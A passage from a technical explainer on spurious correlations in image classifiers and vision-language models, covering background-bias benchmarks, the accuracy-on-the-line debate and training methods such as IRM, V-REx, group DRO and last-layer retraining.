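GPT-4V may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model used the cue, because the test has no matching pictures without it. Yang and colleagues add that a model may recognise the object correctly and still choose a spurious description of it. A model may also answer correctly without using the object in the picture. The Decoder reports a Stanford study in which models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70 to 80% of their results on common image benchmarks when the researchers left out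 the images. The study didn't test backgrounds, but it is a reason to trust paired tests, which change only the cue, more than a single score.

### Unlearning the background

In August 2026, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* introduced PURGE, which combines a test for spurious correlations with a method meant to remove them. Its most successful variant sorts photographs into four groups by whether they contain an object and whether they contain its usual surroundings. Two groups are used for training, a "retain" set with the object but not the surroundings and a "forget" set with the surroundings but not the object. The other two are used only for evaluation.

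The model learns to keep answering "yes" to "Is there a cow in the image?" on the retain set and to stop doing so on the forget set. The loss that worked best adds two terms:

−log P(yes | retain picture) + (2λ/β) log[1 + (P(yes | forget picture) / P₀(yes | forget picture))^β]

P₀ is the probability from the original model, λ sets the strength of forgetting and β its sharpness. The second term falls towards zero as the new model's probability of "yes" drops below the original's, so lowering that probability further reduces the term less and less. A simpler alternative adds λ log P(yes | forget picture) instead, but this has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it until it damages the model.

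The table shows accuracy in per cent on held-out pictures from all four groups, before and after treatment.

| Model | Average before | Worst group before | Average after | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4 | 32.0 | 77.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7 | 46.3 | 82.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8 | 47.5 | 77.2 | 59.2 |

If the test uses the same yes-or-no questions as the training, random guessing would score 50% in every group. In their worst group, all three original models scored below 50%, and the treated ones scored only about 10 points above it. Qwen3.5-9B, from 2026, did no better before treatment than the slightly older Qwen3-VL-8B. These are small open models, so their scores are a poor guide to how the much larger models available in late 2026 would perform.

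In another test on pictures without the object, an untreated model reported the object 56% to 65% of the time, compared with 12% to 23% for the treated versions. The untreated rates are far higher than any in the SpurLens table, and some of the difference may come from how the researchers made the pictures. In one of the three sets, they blanked out the object but left a hole in its shape, so a model that reported a cow may have been using the outline as well as the grass. But the untreated model still reported the object 56% of the time in the set of photographs that had never contained it.

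The treatment leaves the vision encoder fixed and changes the language model and, for two of the three models, the projector. For LLaVA, the share of objects in its captions that were not in the picture fell from 23.6% to 15.5% when only the language model was changed, and to 6.6% when the projector was changed too. So even if the bias starts in the encoder, as Hosseini and colleagues' results suggest, the encoder must pass on enough information about the object for the rest of the model to do better.

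*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports almost no harm from the treatment. On *MM-SPUBENCH*, 464 of LLaVA's answers changed from wrong to right, and only 18 changed from right to wrong. But this check covered only three benchmarks for hallucination and spurious cues, not a broad sample of ordinary questions like the one on which SpuriVerse fine-tuning lowered scores by 14 points or more. The paper also gives two different scores for the treated LLaVA on *MM-SPUBENCH*, 71.9% and 78.3%. The untreated model scored 59.7%, well above the 32.59% that a LLaVA-1.6 of similar size scored in 2024, so differences in set-up can affect scores as much as the treatment does.

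### Has the model already seen the new domain?

When a model is trained on much of the web, it is hard to know which domains were missing from its training data, and so which tests measure out-of-domain accuracy. Suppose builders fine-tune a CLIP model on cows and camels from the two countries and test it in a third, where p = 0.1. If it does well, it may have learned to recognise the animals by shape, or its pretraining data may have included thousands of pictures from the third country. In the second case, the test is out-of-domain only relative to the fine-tuning data.

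Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found several standard benchmarks for distribution shift in CLIP's training data. CLIP's high scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of generalisation. Training data could also raise scores without containing the same photographs. On Colored MNIST, a single training domain with a reversed correlation was enough to double ERM's accuracy in a hidden domain with an even stronger reversal. A few million web pictures of animals in unusual places could similarly raise CLIP's accuracy.

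A model that recognises a cow on a beach may have seen that very photograph in training, other cows on beaches, or cows and beaches only separately. Only in the third case would its success show that it can recognise a cow in a setting where it has never seen one. Testing this directly means removing all cows on beaches from the pretraining data and retraining the model, which is expensive and requires access to the data. OpenAI has not published the data behind its CLIP models, so outsiders can't run this test on them.

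The tests in this section differ in how well they avoid images that the models may have seen in training. CounterAnimal uses the latest photographs from iNaturalist, so older training data is less likely to contain exact copies, though it may well contain similar photographs. SpuriVerse includes newly generated pictures, but their generator also learned from existing images. SpurLens uses ImageNet and COCO, which have been public for more than a decade. Successes on all three tests are therefore hard to interpret, but failures are not. If GPT-4o-mini misses a third of the objects in COCO photographs that lack the usual cue, having seen similar photographs in training would make that result more worrying.

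## What in-domain accuracy and held-out domains can reveal

Builders usually have one accuracy score for pictures like those in the training data and perhaps another for a domain they left out of training. A large 2021 study suggests that in-domain accuracy is a good guide to accuracy in other domains. This does not establish that a classifier with high in-domain accuracy ignores the background.

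### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 trained models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. They trained many models on the same dataset, then measured each one's accuracy on held-out examples from that dataset and on examples from a different distribution. They plotted each model as a point, with in-domain accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-domain accuracy on the vertical axis.

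They stretched both axes with the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3, so small differences near 100% take up more room. On these axes, the points often fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed out-of-domain accuracy that the line accounts for.

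| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite pictures) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

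Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training it for longer or using between 1% and 80% of the training data moved it along the line but not off it. The line usually ran below the diagonal, so models lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount.

Many people took this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If the best models got their in-domain accuracy by relying on grass and sand, they should do worse than the others when the backgrounds change, and the line would slope downwards. In these plots it slopes upwards. This interpretation also fits the finding that ordinary training does about as well as specialised methods on DomainBed, a standard collection of tests on held-out domains.

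Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored at a new hospital between about 50%, the level of guessing, and 95%. The weakest fit in the table is for wildlife cameras in new places, the closest of these tests to the cow on the beach.

### What a rising line can hide

The running example shows how the line can rise even when every model uses the background. Suppose a classifier goes by the background for a randomly chosen share q of the pictures and by the animal's shape for the rest. If the shape gives the right answer with probability s, the classifier's accuracy in a domain with background agreement p is

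(1 − q) s + q p

Suppose we train two such classifiers on the pooled countries (p = 0.85) and test them in a new country. Accuracies are in per cent.

| How the two classifiers differ | p in the new country | Weaker classifier, in-domain → new | Stronger classifier, in-domain → new | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One uses only shape (s = 0.75), the other only background | 0.9 | 75 → 75 | 85 → 90 | Rises |
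| The same two classifiers | 0.1 | 75 → 75 | 85 → 10 | Falls |
| Both use the background for a fifth of the pictures, but one reads shapes better (s = 0.6 and 0.9) | 0.1 | 65 → 50 | 89 → 74 | Rises |

With p = 0.9 in the new country, the line rises because the stronger classifier does better in both places by using the background, which happens to predict the label in both.

The two classifiers that differ in how well they recognize shapes each lose 15 points in the new country because the background misleads them. They rely on it equally, so the better one stays better and the line still rises. A rising line therefore means that whatever separates good models from bad ones in-domain also helps in the new domain, but the models may still rely on the background. The distance between the line and the diagonal is better evidence of that reliance, although a drop can have many other causes, such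 as worse light.

### Falling lines on real data

In theory, accuracy on held-out domains can fall as in-domain accuracy rises, but for some years hardly anyone reported this. A large 2022 study by Wenzel and others found several patterns across many datasets, but no trade-off between in-domain accuracy and robustness. In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such studies had compared the wrong models.

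They worked mainly with Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had already trained from different random starting points, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data. Ten random seeds for each combination gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a loss that pushes the 24 apart:

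loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (gradient of classifier i) · (gradient of classifier j)

The sum runs over all pairs of classifiers. Each gradient shows which of the network's features would change that classifier's answer most, so the penalty is large when two classifiers depend on the same features. Using this penalty produced another 24,000 classifiers with a much wider range of accuracies.

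When Teney and colleagues plotted the results separately for each of the ten networks, accuracy at the new hospital often rose with in-domain accuracy up to a point and then fell. The drop is obvious among the deliberately varied classifiers but small among the ordinary ones, where it came from longer training and is hard to see in some of the plots.

They could also make the pattern disappear by keeping only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and putting all ten networks on one plot. The points then formed a vertical line, with similar in-domain accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital, as the 2022 study had found. Differences between the starting networks had hidden the trend within each of them.

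The way researchers choose models can also hide a trade-off. Teney and colleagues criticise the study that introduced Spawrious, the test with dog breeds on changed backgrounds, for tuning every method for in-domain accuracy and then reporting no correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. All the methods scored 98% to 99% in-domain, which left almost no variation with which to detect one. A builder who keeps only the model with the best in-domain score has the same problem, because this discards any model that scores slightly lower because it doesn't rely on the background.

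Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets. One consists of abstracts of scientific papers, where the new data come from a different period. Another is Waterbirds, which is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs because its makers chose the correlation. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are, but their results show that a builder can't assume accuracy on new domains will rise with in-domain accuracy.

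If models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse on held-out domains, that isn't proof of a spurious feature either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

### When a held-out domain is informative

Suppose the builders of the cow classifier train on the country with p = 0.8 and hold out the one with p = 0.9. In the blurry version of the example, where the shape is right 75% of the time, the classifier learns the background rule. It scores 80% in-domain and 90% in the held-out country. The test doesn't expose the problem, and the builders might even think the classifier generalises unusually well.

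If they swap the countries, the background rule's score falls from 90% to 80%, which looks like an ordinary loss of accuracy in a new place. The shape rule would still score 75%, so the background rule remains more accurate.

The shape rule is more accurate than the background rule on a held-out domain only if p is below 0.75 there. The same threshold applies to classifiers that use the background only some of the time, because (1 − q) × 0.75 + q p is below 0.75 only when p is. The shape rule can therefore be more accurate even when most cows still stand on grass, as they do at p = 0.6.

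The test is weak when p is just below the threshold. At p = 0.7, the two rules differ by 5 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 6 points with 100 test pictures and about 2 with 1,000. At p = 0.1, the rules differ by 65 points, so almost any test would distinguish them.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive a general condition of this kind and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper by three of them, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition in words. Outside the training domains, the non-causal correlation must either reverse or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio. In the running example, the correlation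 reverses when p is below 0.5, and when p is between 0.5 and 0.75, it is too weak to compete with the shape.

According to Salaudeen and colleagues, accuracy on the line disappears when the condition holds. They can therefore audit existing benchmarks without knowing which features are spurious, by training many models, plotting their in-domain accuracy against their held-out accuracy, and looking for the line. They found that most leading datasets still show it and call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, the two main collections. It advises researchers to prefer benchmarks without the line and to avoid averaging results across datasets.

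The audit supports Salaudeen and Koyejo's earlier suspicion that the held-out domains in standard benchmarks are too similar to the training domains. But a rising line only suggests a problem with a benchmark, because the line also depends on which models are plotted. In the example with two models that read shapes, the line rose in a domain with p = 0.1, even though that domain would immediately expose a model that used only the background. Teney and colleagues' vertical line shows the same dependence in real data.

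Standard benchmarks may also be too easy for pretrained models as large as CLIP. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) compared the domains within these benchmarks, using a network that estimates how unfamiliar a picture is, and found that they are not well separated. CLIP's high accuracy on the benchmarks is a further sign that they are too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that the usual evaluation procedure may also leak information about the test domain into the model.

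### Searching for the pictures that reverse the trend

A benchmark can also contain the right kind of shift but obscure its effect by averaging over all the pictures. In the country with p = 0.9, 100 of the 1,000 animals stand on the unusual background. The background rule gets all 100 wrong and the shape rule gets 75 of them right, but the other 900 pictures make up 90% of the overall score. The line would slope downward if it were plotted using only those 100 pictures.

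Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for such subsets without knowing what the groups are. Their method, OODSelect, has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training domains, and measure the in-domain accuracy of each.
2. Record in a large table which model classifies which out-of-domain example correctly.
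3. Fix a subset size S and give every example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

   correlation(in-domain accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ (S − sum of the weights)²

4. Take the selected examples and compute the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

The second term in the formula keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The next table gives the largest subset of each test set that still counts as inverse, meaning a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The last column uses the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, so a few extreme models affect it less.

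| Test set | Size of subset | Share of test set | Correlation, full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
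| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays have an inverse subset larger than half of the test set. That subset contains 45,000 X-rays, 63% of the total, and has a strong correlation of −0.91. In the PACS and hospital 5 subsets, the rank correlation is positive, so the inverse pattern probably comes from a few unusual models. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions, which is true for the X-rays but not for these two subsets.

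The pictures selected from the wildlife camera include bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. This fits the idea that the models had learned cues that work only in good conditions, but the evidence is only a few examples.

### Could the search create the pattern?

If a test set is made of pictures chosen because better models get them wrong, better models will score badly on it whatever features they use. For example, suppose two models make different mistakes, and the test set keeps only the pictures that the weaker one gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. The weaker model will score 100% and the stronger one 0%.

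As the main safeguard, Salaudeen and colleagues split the models, using 60% to select the pictures, 20% to choose settings, and the last 20% to compute the correlations in the table. A pattern caused by accidental mistakes of particular models should disappear in new ones. But the new models had the same training data as the old ones and often the same architecture, so the researchers also selected pictures using some families of networks and tested the selection on others, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The inverse correlation in the X-rays became weaker but remained.

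Salaudeen and colleagues compared the selected subsets with others of the same size. Random subsets gave nearly the same positive correlation as the full test set, except at very small sizes. Subsets of the pictures that CLIP represents as least like the training data also tended to give positive correlations. Subsets of the pictures that most models got wrong usually gave correlations near zero, so the researchers conclude that the method doesn't simply find difficult pictures or wrong labels.

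That last comparison is less convincing than the others. If every model gets every picture in a subset wrong, accuracy doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with anything. Wrong labels also produce an inverse correlation. With two possible labels, a perfect classifier scores 0% on mislabeled pictures, while a coin flip scores 50%. Among the 5,000 to 10,000 X-rays that models most often misclassified, the correlation was between −0.37 and −0.44.

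Another of their experiments provides some evidence that wrong labels are not the main cause of the inverse pattern. They tested image-text models on the selected subsets without training them for the task. Models that were more accurate in-domain were also more accurate on the subsets, with correlations of at least 0.62. If wrong labels were the main cause, the better image-text models should have done worse on the subsets too. The inverse pattern therefore seems to depend on what models learn from the training domains. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this result as robustness, because the image-text models may have seen all of these datasets before, or none of them.

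The size of a subset is also easy to misread, because the method selects for a low correlation, not a large drop in accuracy. Suppose every model gets 900 pictures right, and accuracy on another 100 drops from 60% to 40% as models improve in-domain. Accuracy on all 1,000 drops only from 96% to 94%, but the correlation can still be −1. A subset with 77% of the X-rays may therefore contain many that don't lower any model's accuracy. On the full set, models with higher in-domain accuracy still did better at the new hospital.

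All of these checks reuse the same pictures, so they show that the pattern carries over to new models, but not that someone could recognise the troublesome X-rays in a new batch. The subset differs from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in some conditions of the lung lining, and in how often medical devices are visible. The share of X-rays without any finding is almost the same (39% against 38%), so a change in the mix of labels can't explain the result. But none of the differences identifies the feature that misled the models, and automatic descriptions of the selected photographs in other datasets were too inconsistent to help.

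There is good evidence that some standard test sets contain many examples on which better models do worse, but weaker evidence about why. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that accuracy on the line "is often" an artefact of averaging. In the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference, they wrote that it "can be", which fits the results better.

### What a tester can do

The simplest improvement is to report accuracy by group. This works even on a shuffled in-domain test set, without pictures from a new country, as long as somebody has labelled the backgrounds. On the 2,000 pooled pictures, the background rule correctly classifies 100% of the animals on their usual background and 0% of the others, while the blurry shape rule correctly classifies 75% of both groups.

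Group accuracies also allow a forecast. If only the background agreement changes, accuracy in a new domain is

p × (accuracy on usual backgrounds) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on unusual backgrounds)

A classifier that scores 95% and 60% on these two groups would score about 90% on the pooled countries and 63.5% at p = 0.1. The forecast fails if the pictures within each group also change, for example if cows on beaches stand further from the camera.

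Accuracy estimates are unreliable for small groups. A test set of 400 pooled pictures contains about 30 cows on sand, which gives a standard error of about 8 points for an accuracy of 75%. The larger weakness is that the tester has to know which groups to make. Stanford HAI describes a classifier for collapsed lungs that used chest tubes as a cue, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Splitting the patients by whether they have a tube would expose this, but only if the tester had thought of tubes. OODSelect works without named groups but needs labelled pictures from the new domain and, for some datasets, thousands of trained models.

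A tester can also look for a domain where the correlation reverses, or at least becomes weaker than the feature the classifier should use. For cows, that might be a coastal region where herds graze on the beach. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, which are unplanned events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation. As with the camera traps, a low score in such a domain doesn't show which change was responsible. A high score is evidence only about the correlations that reversed there, so a classifier could do well on the beach images and still depend on a watermark that appears in both those and the training images.

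Swapping backgrounds isolates the cause much better. If the tester moves every animal between grass and sand, the background rule gives a different answer every time and the shape rule never does. Counting the changed answers doesn't require labels. The tester should also record confidence, because a classifier can keep the right answer with much lower confidence, as in the sharper version of the running example.

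Any such test needs a control for the effect of pasting, like the one Xiao and colleagues used. The swap also covers only the backgrounds the tester thought to include, and it doesn't change the animal's pose or size. A classifier that recognises cows partly because they stand side-on in the middle of the frame would pass, but could still fail on a cow lying down at the edge.

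## Methods for making a classifier ignore the background

Builders who find that their classifier relies on grass can try to train it not to. The pooled pictures and animal labels aren't enough, because in the blurry version of the running example, where shape gives the right label 75% of the time, the rule that follows the background fits them best. Every method therefore needs something more, such as the domain each picture came from, the background it shows, a guess at which pictures are exceptions, or new pictures.

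### One classifier that is optimal in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs a domain label for each picture but no labels for backgrounds. It splits the classifier into two parts. The first part, Φ, turns a picture into a list of features, and the second, w, turns those features into an answer. Arjovsky and colleagues state the aim as a constrained problem:

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible second part for Φ in every training domain e

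Suppose Φ passes on only the background. The best w is then 80% confident in the first country and 90% confident in the second, so no single w is best in both, and the constraint excludes this Φ. If Φ passes on only the shape, the best w is 75% confident in both countries, so the constraint allows this Φ. The constraint also allows a Φ that passes on nothing, with a w that always answers 50%, but this has a higher loss than using the shape.

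Checking the constraint exactly would mean finding the best w for every domain each time Φ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and lets Φ produce the final score:

Σ R_e(Φ) + λ Σ [slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]²

The slope is the rate at which the loss in domain e would change if all the scores grew slightly. If it isn't zero, the classifier is too confident or not confident enough in that domain, and a different w would lower the loss there.

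The penalty weight λ has to be large. In the blurry example, the ERM rule, which combines both cues, has a total log loss of 0.71 over the two countries, compared with 1.12 for the shape rule. The ERM rule is slightly overconfident in the first country and underconfident in the second, but its squared slopes add up to only 0.0067. The shape rule therefore beats it only if λ is above about 62.

On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.8% in the training domains and 66.9% in the test domain, where the colours were reversed. In that test domain, ERM scored 17.1% and the network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that this comparison favoured IRM, because its settings were the best of a random selection, judged by a score that included accuracy in the test domain, while the settings for ERM were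 arbitrary. The result shows that the penalty can make a network largely ignore colour, but it doesn't show that people without access to the test domain would have found the right settings.

### Penalising differences in risk

V-REx, the simpler of two methods in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, also uses domain labels. It replaces the weighted combinations of domains with a penalty on the variance of their risks:

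Σ R_e + β Var(R_1, …, R_m)

The background rule has error rates of 20% and 10%, which add up to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule's error rates add up to 0.5 and have no variance. Measured by these error rates, the shape rule scores better once β, the weight on the variance, is above 80. A large β can make training accept more errors in the easier domain to match the harder one. Choosing the shape rule here requires this, even though it looks perverse.

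V-REx scored 68.7% in the reversed domain of Colored MNIST. It used IRM's settings with only the penalty changed, so it also benefited indirectly from the test domain.

V-REx does poorly when the noise differs between domains, as in the earlier regression example, while IRM does poorly when the mix of pictures differs. In three versions of Colored MNIST, the training domains also differed in their proportions of labels, digits or shades of colour. When these differences were large, IRM did not beat chance in the test domain with any of 340 random settings, while V-REx did so with 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of them.

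### How many domains are enough?

Suppose a classifier receives the animal's shape and two measurements of the scene, the greenness of the ground and the blueness of the sky. In the first country, pictures of cows are on average 2 units greener and 1 unit bluer than pictures of camels. In the second, they are 1 unit greener and 2 units bluer. Each measurement's relation to the label differs between the countries, but the sum of the two is 3 units higher for cows in both. If the noise is also the same, the sum looks perfectly invariant, so IRM allows the classifier to use it, and doing so lowers the loss. In a third country, where cows stand on sand under grey skies, the sum could be lower for cows than for camels.

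*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this. In its model, the features follow normal distributions. Some have a stable relation to the label, and d_e others have a relation that varies between domains. If the pictures are a linear function of these features, IRM needs more than d_e training domains. With d_e or fewer, some solution almost always satisfies the constraint, uses the unstable features and has a lower loss than the best invariant classifier. More pictures from the same domains don't help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

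Colored MNIST meets the requirement of having more training domains than unstable features, since it has two domains and one unstable feature, the colour. Photographs from different countries can differ in ground, sky, season, camera and much else, and builders rarely have enough domains to outnumber those features.

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear classifier that uses only the stable features on pictures resembling those from a training domain, and all the features, as ERM would, on everything else. The second case adds very little to the IRM penalty, because the share of training pictures that fall into it shrinks exponentially as the number of unstable features grows. In a sufficiently different domain, the classifier gives the same answers as ERM on almost every picture. If the correlations there are strongly reversed, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

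The theorem shows that such a classifier exists and incurs almost no penalty, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, which lets the classifier memorise them. Two countries with the same kinds of grass and sand overlap a great deal, so this failure seems less likely in the cow example than the mistake with the sum of greenness and blueness.

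### What the practical penalty misses

IRMv1 checks only one number per domain. Kamath and colleagues show the consequences with a two-bit version of Colored MNIST, in which one bit represents the digit and the other the colour. The digit indicates the right label 90% of the time in every domain. The colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. The label is +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the label. The table gives the losses of the best classifier under each objective, assuming unlimited data. "Linear IRM" is the objective that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows.

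| Domain | ERM | Full IRM | Linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour right 80% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, colour right 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, colour right 10% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM does worse than ERM in the test domain. All three classifiers follow the digit, so they make the same mistakes and differ only in confidence. The linear IRM classifier outputs 0.956 for the digit's label when the colour agrees with the digit and 0.294 when it doesn't. In the training domain where the colour is right 80% of the time, the correct averages are 0.946 and 0.385. The classifier is therefore too confident when the colour agrees and not confident enough when it doesn't, and the two errors cancel in the slope. Full IRM would reject this classifier because it checks every output value separately. Adding training domains doesn't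 change the result as long as the colour is right more than 72% of the time in each of them.

When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on digit images with these percentages, IRMv1 and ERM had similar test losses, although IRMv1 was clearly better on the original Colored MNIST. Whether the penalty helps can therefore depend on a few percentages that builders don't control.

Linear IRM can also fail when data is limited. In an example with three training domains, changing the percentages by no more than half a point, as sampling might, left a classifier that always outputs zero as the only solution to linear IRM. A finite λ avoids this, but there is no accepted way to choose λ.

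### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods, including ERM, IRM and group DRO, on the seven datasets of DomainBed. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings per method and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They also varied how they chose among the settings. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domains, in per cent.

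| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Pictures from the hidden domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

The best of the nine methods averaged 67.2% accuracy, only 0.2 points more than ERM, when settings were chosen on held-out pictures from the training domains. V-REx later scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST with settings chosen the same way, also level with ERM.

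IRM clearly beats ERM on Colored MNIST when researchers tune its settings on images from the hidden domain, but the advantage disappears when they tune on images from the training domains. As in the running example, the classifier that uses the unstable cue scores better on the training domains, so tuning on them favours a small λ, the weight on IRM's penalty. With a small enough λ, IRM behaves like ERM.

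IRM didn't help much on photographs, even with the better choice of settings. On the wildlife camera images, ERM reached 52.7% and IRM 50.9%. Part of the reason may be that many standard benchmarks don't penalise reliance on spurious features, as the later audit found. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also gave ERM a larger network than most earlier studies had used, and trained it with random crops, flips and colour changes. Their results are good evidence that earlier papers had compared new methods with weak versions of ERM, but weaker evidence about how the methods handle cases like cows on a beach.

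*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (June 2026) suggests two reasons why methods like IRM help on some datasets and not on others. One is that the training domains may vary too little. In one of the paper's linear models, the number of pictures needed per domain is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the relation between the spurious features and the label varies across domains. Doubling γ cuts the number needed to a quarter, and if γ is zero, no amount of data is enough. The domains also have to vary in every spurious direction, so pictures from a few very different countries can help more than pictures from many similar ones.

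The other reason is that finding the invariant feature can take too much computation. The paper constructs problems in which data from two domains is enough to identify the feature by checking every candidate, but no fast algorithm can find it. This result relies on the unproved assumption that a related search problem is hard, and it concerns the worst case. The paper counts Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds among the easier problems.

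Its experiments also suggest that better data can matter more than a better method. When the training domains of Waterbirds shared a strong background correlation, worst-group accuracy was 68% for ERM, 74% for IRM and 79% for group DRO. Without the shared correlation, ERM reached 84%, more than IRM or group DRO achieved with it. This is unsurprising, since the background no longer predicted the label in the pooled data.

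### Labels for the background

Knowing each picture's background is much more useful than knowing its country. Mixtures of the two countries only cover values of p between 0.8 and 0.9, whereas every domain in the running example, including the one at p = 0, is a mixture of the same four groups. A classifier with an error rate of at most 25% in each group therefore has an error rate of at most 25% in every one of these domains, provided that only the proportions of the groups change.

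The simplest way to use such labels is to sample the groups equally during training. The Waterbirds dataset has 3,498 images of landbirds on land and 56 of waterbirds on land, so the model sees each of the 56 about 62 times as often as each of the 3,498. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 85.8% and lowered accuracy on landbirds on land from 99.7% to 96.8%.

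Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights as training proceeds. Applied to these groups instead of domains, it minimises

max over q of Σ q_g L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g and the weights q_g are nonnegative and add up to 1. After each step, it updates them:

q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h)

Suppose the four groups start with equal weights, and one has a loss of 1.5 while the others have losses of 0.1. With a step size η of 0.01, the high-loss group's weight grows from 25% to about 57% after 100 steps if the losses stay the same. As the network improves on that group, its loss falls and its weight stops growing.

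Group DRO only works while the groups' losses still differ. A large network can memorise all 56 waterbirds on land, and then every group's loss is near zero, leaving no differences to base the group weights on. Small groups also make the early steps unreliable. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, found that worst-group accuracy was roughly 4.8 points lower when they started group DRO immediately than when they first trained for two passes with equal group weights.

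Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and others introduced, needs background labels only for a small extra set of pictures. It first trains a network with ERM, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer from scratch on equal numbers of pictures from each group. The idea is that the network has already learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gives too much weight to the background.

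*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 73.2% for ERM, 89.9% for group DRO and 92.9% for DFR. Yadav and colleagues list 70.8%, 91.6% and 92.3% for the same methods. DFR is ahead in both lists, but by less than a point in the second, so its lead over group DRO is uncertain. Both methods beat ERM by more than 16 points in each list.

DFR's result is encouraging because it shows that a network trained with ERM can learn good features even when it doesn't use them. DFR retrains only the last layer, so it can't add features that the network never learned. Some of the good features in Waterbirds networks may come from pretraining, since these networks usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird.

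### Finding the exceptions without labels

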